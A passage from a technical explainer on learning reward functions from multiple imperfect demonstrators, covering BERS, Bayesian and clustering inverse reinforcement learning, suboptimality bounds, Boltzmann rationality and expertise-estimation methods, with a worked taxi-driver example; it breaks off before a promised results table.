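You and Kurniawati also compared versions of GLiBRL with and without noise estimation on robot-arm tasks. Estimating the noise substantially reduced errors in predicting the next state. The difference was smaller for rewards. It was also harder to interpret, because more successful policies earn larger rewards, which lead to larger prediction errors. The experiments therefore provide weaker support for estimating the noise when predicting rewards, which is what BERS does.

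### Training the encoder

BERS trains the encoder to maximise the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability of the recorded rewards after averaging over every possible w and σ² according to the prior. For one head, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −(n/2) log 2π + ½ log det Λ₀ − ½ log det Λ + α₀ log β₀ − α log β + log Γ(α) − log Γ(α₀),

where det is the determinant and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The −α log β term favours features that explain the rewards well. The −½ log det Λ term penalises large or numerous features, which could fit almost anything.

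This is the standard formula, which appears in *Latent variable modeling with random features* (2020) and, for a prior mean of zero, in *Bayesian model selection for multilevel models using integrated likelihoods* (2022). Equation (5) in the BERS paper reverses the signs of all the terms in β and Γ, and has *n*π where −(*n*/2) log 2π should be.

Training the encoder with the printed formula will make it useless. For the rewards 2, 2, 1 and 3, the standard formula gives −7.63 with the constant feature and −9.89 with zero in its place, so the feature that explains the data correctly scores higher. The printed formula gives 14.9 with the feature and 18.8 without it. When the prior mean is zero, features that equal zero everywhere always maximise the printed formula. The experiments could hardly have worked this way, so the error is presumably only in the text.

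Gimelfarb and colleagues used an encoder with two hidden layers of 200 units each, except that the first layer had 300 for the supply chain. The encoder produced 20 features, each between −1 and 1, and they added a constant. As in the worked example, the prior for every coefficient had a mean of 0 and a precision of 1. They pretrained the encoder on 4,000 batches of 64 records from the demonstrators. After the target task began, they kept training it on a mixture of old and new records so that it would not lose the features it had already learned.

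### Where the assumptions can fail

BERS assumes that every reward function is linear in the shared features. Gimelfarb and colleagues argue that this is not restrictive, because each task's reward function could itself be a feature. This shows that suitable features exist, but the encoder still has to learn them from recorded rewards. Suppose the target task penalises engine noise because the new route runs past a hospital. If no driver's reward depended on noise, pretraining does not train the encoder to represent it. Later training on the target's rewards can add the missing feature, but the early comparisons will not include it.

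Twenty features may also be too few for a complex task. In robot-arm experiments by You and Kurniawati, prediction errors fell as the number of reward features increased from 32 to 512, although the success rate changed little.

Assuming normally distributed noise makes the estimates sensitive to rare, extreme rewards. If the driver in the worked example crashes and receives a fifth reward of −20, μ drops from 1.6 to −2 and the coefficient variance rises from 0.36 to 13.2. To limit this effect, Gimelfarb and colleagues dropped the 2.5% of supply-chain records with the highest and lowest rewards. In driving, the lowest rewards may well come from crashes, and dropping them would remove the best evidence of how much each goal penalises a crash.

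BERS also treats the demonstrators' coefficients as independent of each other once the data are known, and calls this "a very mild assumption". If two drivers work for the same taxi firm and have similar goals, the assumption is mainly inefficient, because records from one driver can't improve the estimate for the other. The heads' dependence on a single encoder is a more serious problem. If the encoder represents safety badly, every driver's safety coefficient will be wrong in a related way. The posterior variances don't include this error because they treat the encoder's features as exact.

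### Is the uncertainty reliable away from the data?

An estimate is *calibrated* if its stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong, so that 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. BERS is a Bayesian last-layer model, also called a neural linear model, which treats only the final regression in a Bayesian way. Researchers have tested how well such models are calibrated, mostly by removing a range of inputs from the training data and checking the predictions in the gap.

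The results conflict. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, tested several versions, including one with the same type of prior as BERS and an encoder trained on marginal likelihood. That version did not fail catastrophically in the gaps, but others did. They also found that a model which fits a single value of σ² tends to push it towards zero, and that averaging over σ² helps. However, good results often required extensive tuning of settings such as the prior, which BERS kept fixed.

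Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020) are more pessimistic in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*. They object that Ober and Rasmussen scored models by the probability they gave to the test data, and show that two models can score almost the same when only one is less certain in the gap. They therefore compared the uncertainty inside and outside the gap directly. On four of six real datasets, a conventionally trained model was on average slightly more certain inside the gap, where it had no data, than outside it.

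Thakur and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. Marginal likelihood depends only on the training records, so maximising it does not encourage features that allow for different possibilities elsewhere. They instead train several temporary regressions on the shared features, with a penalty when the regressions' predictions respond alike to changes in the inputs. They then discard these regressions and fit the Bayesian one. This made the model clearly less certain inside the gap on five of the six datasets. In a separate test on artificial data, they froze the features and refitted the regression to data from the gap. The regression fitted the new data easily with their features but not with conventional ones, even when there were more of them. A company could add the same penalty when it trains a BERS encoder.

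Thakur and colleagues prove that training a common type of network on marginal likelihood, without a penalty on its parameters, can make the features grow without limit. The BERS encoder prevents this by keeping each feature between −1 and 1. But the same limit makes the features level off far from the recordings, so the model's uncertainty levels off too, however unfamiliar the road becomes.

Newer papers report improvements. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) adds a step that adjusts the uncertainty outside the training data, and it worked well in simulations. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, report better calibration and better detection of unfamiliar inputs than the methods they compared against. The underlying problem remains, though. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) tested models that sort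 inputs into two classes and found them fairly well calibrated on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data all the standard neural networks of one common type gave probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Calibration is even harder when the model keeps training. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026), also about classification, points out that the usual correction is applied after training and cannot keep a model calibrated while its features are still changing. BERS updates its encoder after every episode of the target task, so a calibration check made before the task may soon be out of date.

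These studies all test predictions, whereas BERS compares coefficients. Learned features have no fixed meaning, so there are no true coefficients to check the estimates against. The company can still test the predictions by holding out one driver's motorway records, training on the rest, and counting how many of the held-out rewards fall within the model's 95% intervals. If far fewer than 95% do, the variances are too small. The held-out records need to show driving that differs from the driver's usual driving, because the model of the nervous driver correctly predicts about 0.42 for her usual driving and would pass a test that contained nothing else.

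## Estimating a demonstrator's goal from actions alone

Most recordings of real drivers show where the car was and what the driver did, but they don't include rewards. The learner therefore has to infer the driver's goal from her actions.

### Scoring a goal by the driving it predicts

Bayesian IRL tries out candidate goals. For each one, it works out how good every action would be, predicts how often a driver with that goal would take it, and compares the prediction with the recording. The usual prediction rule is the *softmax*:

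probability of action *a* in state *s* ∝ exp(η × Q(*s*, *a*)).

Q(*s*, *a*) is the return, under the candidate goal, from taking action *a* in state *s* and then driving as well as possible. η describes how consistently the driver picks the better action. At η = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high η she almost always takes the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any goal fits any behaviour without an assumption about the planner, and this rule provides that assumption.

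Suppose a driver chooses afresh at every step between the hurried, steady and cautious ways of driving, and her choice does not affect what she can do later. Only the immediate reward then matters. At η = 10, three candidate goals predict the following choices:

| Coefficients (speed, safety) | Hurried way | Steady way | Cautious way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
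| 0.2, 0.8 | 2% | 30% | 68% |

If the three goals were equally likely beforehand and she drives the hurried way five times in a row, the posterior probability of the first goal rises to 99.7%.

That looks decisive only because the list of candidate goals is short. A goal with coefficients of 1 on speed and 0 on safety predicts the hurried way 88% of the time, so it fits those five steps better than the goal with 0.8 and 0.2 does. A driver who has the hurried goal but is more consistent than η = 10 implies will therefore look as if she cares only about speed. Separating a driver's consistency from her goal requires further assumptions.

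### Many goals fit the same driving

If the driver always takes her best option, and her two coefficients add up to 1, the hurried way is best for every speed coefficient above 2/3. Coefficients of 0.7, 0.8 and 1 all explain her behaviour perfectly. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers three common models of behaviour: strictly optimal, softmax, and optimal with an added reward for randomness. Under all three, many rewards fit the driver's behaviour even when the learner knows her policy exactly. These rewards form the *feasible set*.

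Some of the ambiguity is trivial, since adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change how anyone drives. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to two less obvious sources. One is states that the driver can never reach, whose rewards cannot affect what she does. The other is *potential shaping*, which adds reward when the driver enters a state and subtracts it when she leaves. Her best policy stays the same, but the size of these changes depends on where each action leads, so the shaped reward can produce different driving on a road with different conditions.

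The ambiguity matters as soon as the options change. Suppose the new route has a wide lane where a car can drive briskly, averaging 0.8 for speed and 0.6 for safety. With a speed coefficient of 0.7, brisk driving earns 0.74 per step and hurried driving earns 0.72. With a coefficient of 0.8, brisk driving earns 0.76 and hurried driving earns 0.78. The two goals were indistinguishable on the old roads, but on the new route the first favors brisk driving and the second favors hurried driving.

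Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods for choosing a reward from the feasible set into three groups. "Best-case" methods take any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy whose regret is smallest under the least favourable reward in the set. This policy can be too conservative and hard to compute. "On-average" methods minimise the expected regret under a prior. For the hurried driver, a uniform prior over speed coefficients from 2/3 to 1 has a mean of 0.83, and planning with that mean leads to driving the hurried way.

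However, spreading probability evenly over rewards favours some behaviours over others. On the new route, spreading the speed coefficient evenly from 0 to 1 gives the cautious way a 33% chance of being the driver's best option, the hurried and brisk ways 25% each, and the steady way 17%. Nothing about the driver justifies making cautious driving twice as likely as steady driving. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the most popular prior has this kind of bias, and they construct priors that treat policies evenly for a learner with no other information. A company with a dozen drivers has other information, since the drivers may resemble each other.

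### A common prior for several drivers

A learner could run IRL separately on each driver, but short recordings would leave each estimate vague. It could also fit one reward to everybody, which would suit none of them if their goals conflict. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found a compromise. In their model, every demonstrator has a separate reward, and all the rewards come from one population whose shape the learner also has to infer. The simplest version of their algorithm works as follows:

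1. Draw a possible population of goals.
2. Draw a reward and a level of consistency for each demonstrator from that population.
3. Calculate how probable everyone's recorded actions are under this draw.
4. Repeat many times, and average the rewards, counting each draw in proportion to that probability.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the model on randomly generated tasks, with one 50-step demonstration per task. The policies it produced lost less return than the demonstrators' own, and their advantage grew with the number of tasks. A version that assumed all demonstrators shared one reward slowly got worse as tasks were added.

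The gain comes from *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate towards the population average, and moves imprecise estimates furthest. Suppose the speed coefficients of nine hurried drivers and one cautious driver average 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.18, and the learner has inferred this population correctly and approximates it with a normal distribution. If the learner estimates a hurried driver's coefficient as 0.6 from a short recording, with a standard error of 0.18, the combined estimate is 0.67, which is closer to her true value of 0.8.

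Suppose an equally short recording of the cautious driver gives the right answer, 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.47, so the learner wrongly predicts that she would prefer the steady way. With nine times as much data, the estimate falls to 0.25, which correctly classifies her as cautious. A common prior therefore distorts the estimate of an outlier's goal most when there is little data about her and the other drivers are much alike. If the target task needs a cautious driver, her goal is the one the company most needs to estimate accurately.

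### Grouping drivers by inferred goal

One remedy is to let the population consist of separate groups. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, points out that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf make no attempt to group recordings with similar rewards. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, do this without fixing the number of groups beforehand. Each recording belongs to a cluster, and each cluster has one reward. The algorithm alternates between reassigning the recordings and improving the clusters' rewards. The probability of assigning a recording to an existing cluster is proportional to

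(number of other recordings in the cluster) × (probability of the recorded actions under the cluster's reward).

For a new cluster, a constant α replaces the number of recordings, and the reward is a fresh draw from the prior.

The first factor makes a recording more likely to join a large cluster. Suppose α is 1 and the cautious driver's recording is added after nine recordings have formed a hurried cluster. Even if the fresh draw matches her goal exactly, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the hurried cluster. At η = 1, each cautious step makes her own goal 1.43 times as likely relative to the hurried one, so her recording needs seven such steps to overcome those odds. Against a cluster of 90 recordings, it needs 13. If she was recorded only on an empty motorway, where both kinds of driver behave identically, a longer recording doesn't help, and she joins the cluster of nine with a probability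 of 90%.

The method works well with enough distinctive data. Choi and Kim simulated three highway drivers: two liked high speed, one in the left lane and the other in the right, and the third liked to drive slower and hit other cars. Each supplied three recordings of 40 steps. The method's average regret was about 0.35, compared with 0.52 for separate IRL on each recording. An older clustering method by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, which requires a maximum number of clusters, had a regret of 0.89 with a maximum of six. With a maximum of three, the true number, its regret was 4.53 because it often got stuck on a poor grouping.

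The mistakes came where goals overlapped. Choi and Kim recorded four people playing *Mario Bros* three times each. Their method put one recording of a player who collected coins but avoided killing enemies into the cluster of an expert who collected coins and killed enemies.

Clustering can also help with the target task. If a trusted driver has recorded one drive for the new route, Choi and Kim's method estimates that driver's goal by taking a weighted average of the clusters' rewards and a reward estimated from the drive alone. Rewards that explain the drive better get more weight, as do those from larger clusters. On the highway, this gave a regret of about 0.31 for new recordings, compared with 0.41 for IRL on the new recording alone. But because larger clusters get more weight, the estimate from a short drive may reflect what most drivers want rather than what the trusted driver wants.

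Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, reimplemented the method and tested it on a grid scattered with coloured objects. They scored how well it grouped the demonstrators, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect grouping. With two kinds of demonstrator, one drawn to red objects and one to blue, it scored 1. When they added a third kind drawn to black, the score fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, because those drawn to blue and those drawn to black often walked through the same cells and the algorithm kept merging them. Trying different values of α did not help.

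Even the perfect grouping did not guarantee accurate goals. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled the true and inferred coefficients to length 1 and found an average distance of 1.355 between them, close to the 1.414 between two lists at right angles, which have nothing in common. They report that the inferred coefficients look right when plotted, which is difficult to reconcile with that figure. One possible reason for the error is that their default grid contained no blue objects. A blue-lover there can only avoid red, so her behaviour can't be used to estimate how much she likes blue.

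Scale is another obstacle. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a dissertation on learning from students and patients, notes that many methods for inferring several goals need a limited set of discrete states and few features, whereas hospital data can have hundreds of continuous features. Demonstrators with different goals may still share constraints, such as speed limits. The method in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) clusters unlabelled demonstrations, then infers a separate preference for each group and the constraints that apply to everyone. It suits, for example, drivers who prefer different speeds but all stay in their lane.

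### When drivers differ only by chance

If the drivers' goals are all imperfect versions of one goal, the learner may not need to identify each of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) assumes that each driver's reward coefficients equal a shared underlying set plus random noise, and that each driver drives optimally for the resulting goal. The learner's task is to drive well according to the underlying goal.

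They recommend matching average feature counts. The learner adds up the discounted speed and safety in each recording, averages these totals across teachers, and finds a policy that matches those averages. Since return is a weighted sum of the totals, the policy's return equals the teachers' average return, whatever the goal is. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does this, as does maximum entropy IRL, a widely used method that picks the most random behaviour consistent with the averages.

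With two features and γ = 0.9, the guarantee requires about 53,000 teachers to ensure with 95% probability that the learner's return is within 1 of the average teacher's, though each teacher needs to drive for only 36 steps. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of teachers may be large, and mention a system built on ethical judgements from 1.3 million people.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the average teacher's expected return is close to the best possible if the noise is small. The shortfall grows with the noise and, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of features. Adding more teachers does not eliminate it, because some always have goals that lead them to drive badly as judged by the underlying goal.

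They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can beat the average teacher, even with unlimited data. Their example has one state and three actions, with features chosen so that each action is best for exactly a third of the teachers. A second underlying goal, with a different best action, produces the same three-way split, so nobody can identify the true goal from the teachers' choices alone.

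A learner can do better in easier cases, such as tasks with one state and normally distributed noise. For these, Noothigattu and colleagues search for the underlying goal that would produce the observed mixture of choices. In simulations with 500 teachers, this method found the best action every time in some settings where the most popular action was almost always wrong. Similarly, in the driving example, a crowd split between hurried and cautious drivers, with few steady ones in between, could be acting on noisy versions of one goal that values speed and safety equally, for which steady driving is best.

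All of this assumes that the differences between drivers are random. If every recorded driver is a courier paid by the trip, they may all favour speed for the same reason. Suppose the underlying goal has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but pay has shifted every driver's weights to 0.8 and 0.2, with the larger weight on speed. Matching their averages then produces the hurried way, which scores 0.6 per step under the underlying goal, while the steady way scores 0.7. Recording more couriers would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate without correcting their shared bias.

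Two groups with opposed goals cause a different failure, because the average depends on how many people are in each. Nine hurried drivers and one cautious driver average 0.84 for speed and 0.36 for safety. A learner that matches these averages scores 0.456 per step on the cautious goal, and its regret over a long drive is 3.24. Copying a randomly chosen driver would be no worse. The theorem's noise assumption also fails. It treats a driver's deviation on speed as independent of her deviation on safety, but the two are related when people trade one for the other. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that teachers whose values are not centred on a reasonable moral system could lead the learner to undesirable behaviour.

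### Declaring how good each demonstrator is

The number of demonstrators matters much less if the learner treats each one as a constraint on the reward instead of a vote. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), the learner observes an optimal expert and several worse ones, and the worse ones can greatly reduce ambiguity about the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues study the case with no optimal expert.

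Their method assumes that each demonstrator, measured by the true reward, falls short of the best possible policy by at most a declared amount, ε, per step on average. The learner keeps only the rewards for which this holds for every demonstrator. The theory uses rewards that are never negative and add up to 1 across all state-action pairs, so that a bound of 0.2 means the same thing for every candidate reward. All the conditions are linear, and standard software can solve the resulting problem when the number of states is manageable.

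Adding a demonstrator can only remove candidate rewards. She removes at least one if her worst shortfall under the remaining rewards is larger than her bound. A demonstrator who visits new states and has a tight bound is therefore useful, while one with a very loose bound removes nothing.

Unlike this approach, methods that maximise likelihood can be misled by a large number of bad demonstrators. Suppose there are two actions and the first is better. One demonstrator, with a declared bound of 0.1, takes the first action nine times in ten, while many others, with a bound of 1, always take the second. Under every reward in the intersection, the second action is at most 0.11 better than the first, however many bad demonstrators there are, because a bound of 1 excludes nothing. A maximum entropy method that fits one reward to all the demonstrators will prefer the second action once there are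 enough bad ones. Kim and colleagues prove that this happens even when the method treats demonstrators with looser bounds as less consistent, and they give a similar counterexample for methods that learn from rankings.

They measure success by the optimal policy's shortfall under the least favourable reward left in the set. Two theorems limit this shortfall, and both assume that the declarations have not excluded the true goal:

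- **Closeness.** The shortfall is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the optimal policy and their declared bounds are small. For example, if a demonstrator in a one-step task takes the best action 95% of the time and has a bound of 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.15.
- **Coverage.** No demonstrator has to be nearly optimal. For every seriously wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator whose constraint excludes it. This requires her declared bound to be close to her actual shortfall under a correct reward, since a loose bound leaves room for wrong ones.

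The coverage theorem implies that a demonstrator with the wrong goal can help locate the right one. Suppose the target is the cautious goal and the only options are the hurried, steady and cautious ways of driving. The hurried driver falls short of the optimum for the target goal by 0.36 per step. Declaring exactly that shortfall leaves speed coefficients of 0.2 and above. Correctly declaring the cautious driver optimal leaves coefficients up to 1/3. Together, the two declarations leave the range from 0.2 to 1/3, which includes the true value, 0.2.

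Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Each demonstrator supplied 100 recordings of 40 steps and ignored any portal it did not know. The table shows the optimal policy's shortfall under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps:

| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
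| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The third row illustrates the coverage theorem. Each demonstrator knows at most one shortcut, but twenty of them are enough to recover nearly the whole goal.

Another experiment used an adapted version of the method to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder for the others. The trained model had to score a perfect solution above one with a single wrong tool name. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, which is worse than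 guessing.

In both experiments, the demonstrators had the same goal but different knowledge. Every demonstrator also had the same bound of 0.1, so the experiments do not show how much harm a badly chosen bound does.

### How a wrong bound deletes the true goal

A one-step task with three actions shows what can go wrong. The rewards add up to 1, and the target task rewards only action 3, so the true reward is (0, 0, 1). A demonstrator with a different goal always takes action 1. The company trusts her and declares a bound of 0.2.

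The learner now keeps only the rewards under which the best action beats action 1 by at most 0.2. This removes about half of the candidates, including the true reward, under which action 3 beats action 1 by a margin of 1. Every remaining reward gives action 3 at most 0.6 and action 1 at least 0.2. The correct bound to declare would have been 1, which excludes no candidates.

Adding demonstrators cannot repair the mistake, because each new one can only remove rewards from the intersection. If someone who always takes action 3 joins with a bound of 0.2, the set still excludes the true reward and still includes (0.6, 0, 0.4), which favours action 1. The learner also gets no warning, because the set never becomes empty. A reward that is equal for every action makes every demonstrator optimal, so it satisfies every declared bound.

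To avoid the constant reward, Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators, on average, most outperform a deliberately poor baseline, such as random behaviour. With only the first demonstrator, that reward is (1, 0, 0), so the learner would take action 1 and earn nothing. Averaging over demonstrators in the last step also makes the method depend once more on how many demonstrators pursue each goal.

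Restricting rewards to known features can expose a contradiction in the company's declarations. If the company wrongly declares that the hurried driver is within 0.1 of the best, the speed coefficient must be at least 0.5. If it also correctly declares the cautious driver optimal, the coefficient must be at most 1/3. No goal with just these two features satisfies both, so the company at least learns that one of its declarations is wrong.

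The second model in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's 2011 paper replaces the fixed limit with a probability distribution over how far each demonstrator falls short. If that distribution is exponential with a mean of 0.2, a shortfall greater than 1 still has a 0.7% chance. A shortfall that large makes the true goal improbable, but later evidence can make it probable again.

Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. If the target task has its own goal, the validation data has to come from that task, because calling a driver nearly optimal for the new route already assumes something about what that route requires.

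### Choosing roads that reveal the goal

If the learner can request new recordings instead of relying on existing ones, it can choose conditions under which the remaining candidate goals predict different driving. The wide lane did this for the hurried driver, because brisk driving there would indicate a speed coefficient below 0.75 and hurried driving would indicate one above it. A road on which all the remaining candidates predict the same driving would not help narrow them down.

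Villin and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with guarantees. The learner has a fixed set of environments, such as simulated roads with different surfaces, and the same expert can demonstrate in any of them. The learner first cycles through them all to get a rough estimate of the reward coefficients. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal most about the combinations of coefficients that are still uncertain, requests a demonstration there, and updates the estimate.

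After the first phase, the regret in the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only how long the first phase takes. An environment outside the set has an additional error that no amount of data removes, because some parts of the reward cannot be inferred from behavior in any of the available environments. For example, if no simulated road passes a school, the company cannot learn how much a driver would slow down for one.

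In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of cycling through the mazes with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random there, which showed that it valued all the cells it could reach equally. In another test, the learner saw 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten environments and then faced 1,000 new environments. Its worst regret was 0.126 with active selection, 0.196 with cycling and 0.244 when all the demonstrations came from a single environment. When the ten environments were all about equally different from each other, active selection had only a small advantage over cycling.

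The mazes and other test environments were small, with at most 49 states. The method also assumes a single expert with one goal and a known level of consistency. A company with a dozen drivers would have to bring each of them back to the simulator, because it may learn nothing about the cautious driver's goal from a road that distinguishes between two candidate goals for the hurried driver.

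## Telling a different goal from a lack of skill

Inferring a driver's goal from her actions requires an assumption about η, the number that describes how consistently she picks the better option. Suppose she can enter a roundabout briskly or wait for a longer gap, and she enters briskly 73% of the time. We would expect exactly this rate if entering briskly is worth 1 unit of reward more to her than waiting and η = 1, but also if it is worth only 0.5 more and she is twice as consistent, with η = 2.

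### What the Boltzmann model can separate

The softmax rule that turns rewards into choices is also called the *Boltzmann model*. For two options, it becomes

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × (reward of A − reward of B))).

If η times the reward gap is 1, the probability is 73%. The probability depends only on this product, so recording the same choice more times cannot separate consistency (η) from the size of the gap. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, lists this among several reasons why behaviour does not determine a reward.

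*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that, with three or more actions, the Boltzmann model is the only rule under which better actions are always more likely and the odds between any two actions depend only on the difference in their values. That is reasonable when the actions are independent, but not when some are near-copies of each other. Suppose a driver is indifferent between overtaking and staying put, and overtakes half the time. If the learner lists "overtake now" and "overtake in a second" as separate actions, the model predicts that an indifferent driver overtakes two-thirds of the time, so the learner will conclude that she dislikes overtaking.

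Fixing the scale of the reward coefficients helps separate a person's goal from how consistently they pursue it. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on personalising models from people's choices, requires the coefficients to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Suppose a driver's choices fit a model in which η, her consistency, multiplied by each coefficient gives 8 for speed and 2 for safety. Because the coefficients add up to 1, η is the sum of these products, 10, and the coefficients are 0.8 and 0.2. If the products were 1.6 and 0.4 instead, the coefficients would be the same but η would be 2, meaning that she pursues the same goal less consistently.

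The choices must also differ in enough ways. The table shows how often four drivers would take the hurried way when offered one alternative:

| Driver | Coefficients (speed, safety) | η | Hurried over cautious | Hurried over steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.8, 0.2 | 10 | 97% | 69% |
| Hurried but erratic | 0.8, 0.2 | 2 | 67% | 54% |
| Nearly balanced, very consistent | 0.6, 0.4 | 30 | 97% | 23% |
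| Cautious | 0.2, 0.8 | 10 | 3% | 6% |

We can't tell the hurried driver from the nearly balanced one if a recording contains only choices between the hurried and cautious ways. Including the steady way as an option lets us tell them apart because it trades speed for safety at a different rate.

The fixed scale assumes that all drivers care equally strongly overall, so the learner will classify a driver who cares half as much about everything as half as consistent. It also rules out negative coefficients, so it cannot represent a driver who wants to cause collisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating someone's consistency requires a calibration reward function, meaning some choices for which the learner already knows the rewards.

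### Scoring demonstrators by skill

Several methods estimate how good each demonstrator is and learn mostly from the good ones. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced ILEED, which learns a policy and everyone's expertise at the same time. Each demonstrator has an expertise level ρ between 0 and 1, which can vary from state to state, and ILEED assumes that

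probability of an action = ρ × (its probability under the optimal policy) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions).

A demonstrator with ρ = 1 acts optimally and one with ρ = 0 acts at random. If there are three actions and one is clearly best, a demonstrator with ρ = 0.7 takes that action 80% of the time. ILEED calculates ρ from two learned lists of numbers, one for the skills a state requires and one for how well the demonstrator has mastered them. It adjusts the policy and both lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

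ILEED can recover good behaviour from very poor data. In a grid world with obstacles, where one demonstrator was competent and nine acted almost at random, its policy earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behavioural cloning. When trained on demonstrations from people steering a robot arm to place a nut on a rod, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the best other method that copied actions. Beliaev and colleagues also grouped chess players by rating. ILEED's estimate of expertise rose with rating, from 0.921 in the weakest group to 0.933 in the strongest, although it was not given the rules of chess.

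Only one of the experiments used demonstrators whose expertise varied between states. Each of the three demonstrators had mastered one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the others. The learned policy combined their strengths and scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator.

Real mistakes are rarely random, however. A learner driver may brake too late at every junction. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, therefore describe each demonstrator with two quantities. *Accuracy* concerns the reward she pursues, which is the true reward plus a personal bias. *Precision* is her consistency, η. If θ is the list of true reward coefficients and ε is her bias, she follows the Boltzmann model with coefficients θ + ε. Their method, IRLEED, repeats these steps:

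1. Predict how each demonstrator would behave under the current estimates.
2. Compare the predicted feature totals with those in her recordings.
3. Adjust her bias to close the gap, and adjust the shared coefficients θ to close everyone's gaps, giving more influence to precise demonstrators.
4. Lower her precision if the predicted behaviour earns more than her recordings under her estimated reward, and raise it if it earns less.

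In a grid world, IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more on average than those of maximum entropy IRL, which treats all the recordings as one expert's. The advantage grew as the demonstrators' accuracy fell, especially when their precision was high, so modelling the bias matters most for people who consistently pursue a slightly wrong reward. In a simulated lunar landing with inaccurate and imprecise demonstrators, IRLEED earned 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, while the same algorithm without the model of skill earned 0.68 times. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, IRLEED did better than the version without the model of skill on a mixture of good and bad recordings, but worse than training on the good recording alone.

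More than one split between the shared goal and the biases can explain the same demonstrations. For example, adding 0.1 to the shared coefficient for speed and subtracting 0.1 from each demonstrator's bias for speed leaves every prediction unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani warn that the shared reward could even shrink to zero, with each demonstrator's behaviour explained entirely by her bias. They penalise large biases to prevent this.

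### Guessing who produced each action

A newer method, from *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), learns mainly from the differences between demonstrators. It assumes that everyone mixes the same two behaviours, one optimal and one suboptimal. A demonstrator's expertise is the share of her records that come from the optimal behaviour.

Suppose two drivers supply equal amounts of data, with expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.1. The better driver produces 90% of the actions that occur only in optimal behaviour and 10% of those that occur only in suboptimal behaviour. We can therefore judge how good an action is by guessing which driver produced it, and the only labels we need are the drivers' names. This would not work if both drivers had the same expertise, because each would be equally likely to have produced any given action.

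The method, LEOS-IL, works as follows:

1. Give each demonstrator a random expertise level between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train a classifier to guess who produced each recorded action. A formula based on the expertise levels links this guess to a score, which is the probability that the action came from the optimal behaviour.
3. Set each demonstrator's expertise to the share of her actions that score above 0.5.
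4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If the final expertise levels are almost identical, start again from new random values.
5. Ask an expert to check a few of the labels, and swap "optimal" and "suboptimal" throughout if most are wrong.
6. Train a policy by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for actions that score higher. Meanwhile, keep correcting the scores, using the learner's own attempts as examples of suboptimal behaviour.

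Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on simulated robots with six demonstrators. They built each demonstrator's 5,000 records by mixing actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an early version of it. Expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in a second test, where all six demonstrators were poor. The table shows the average reward. The last column is for GAIL, a standard imitation method, trained on only the optimal records, which a learner could not normally identify.

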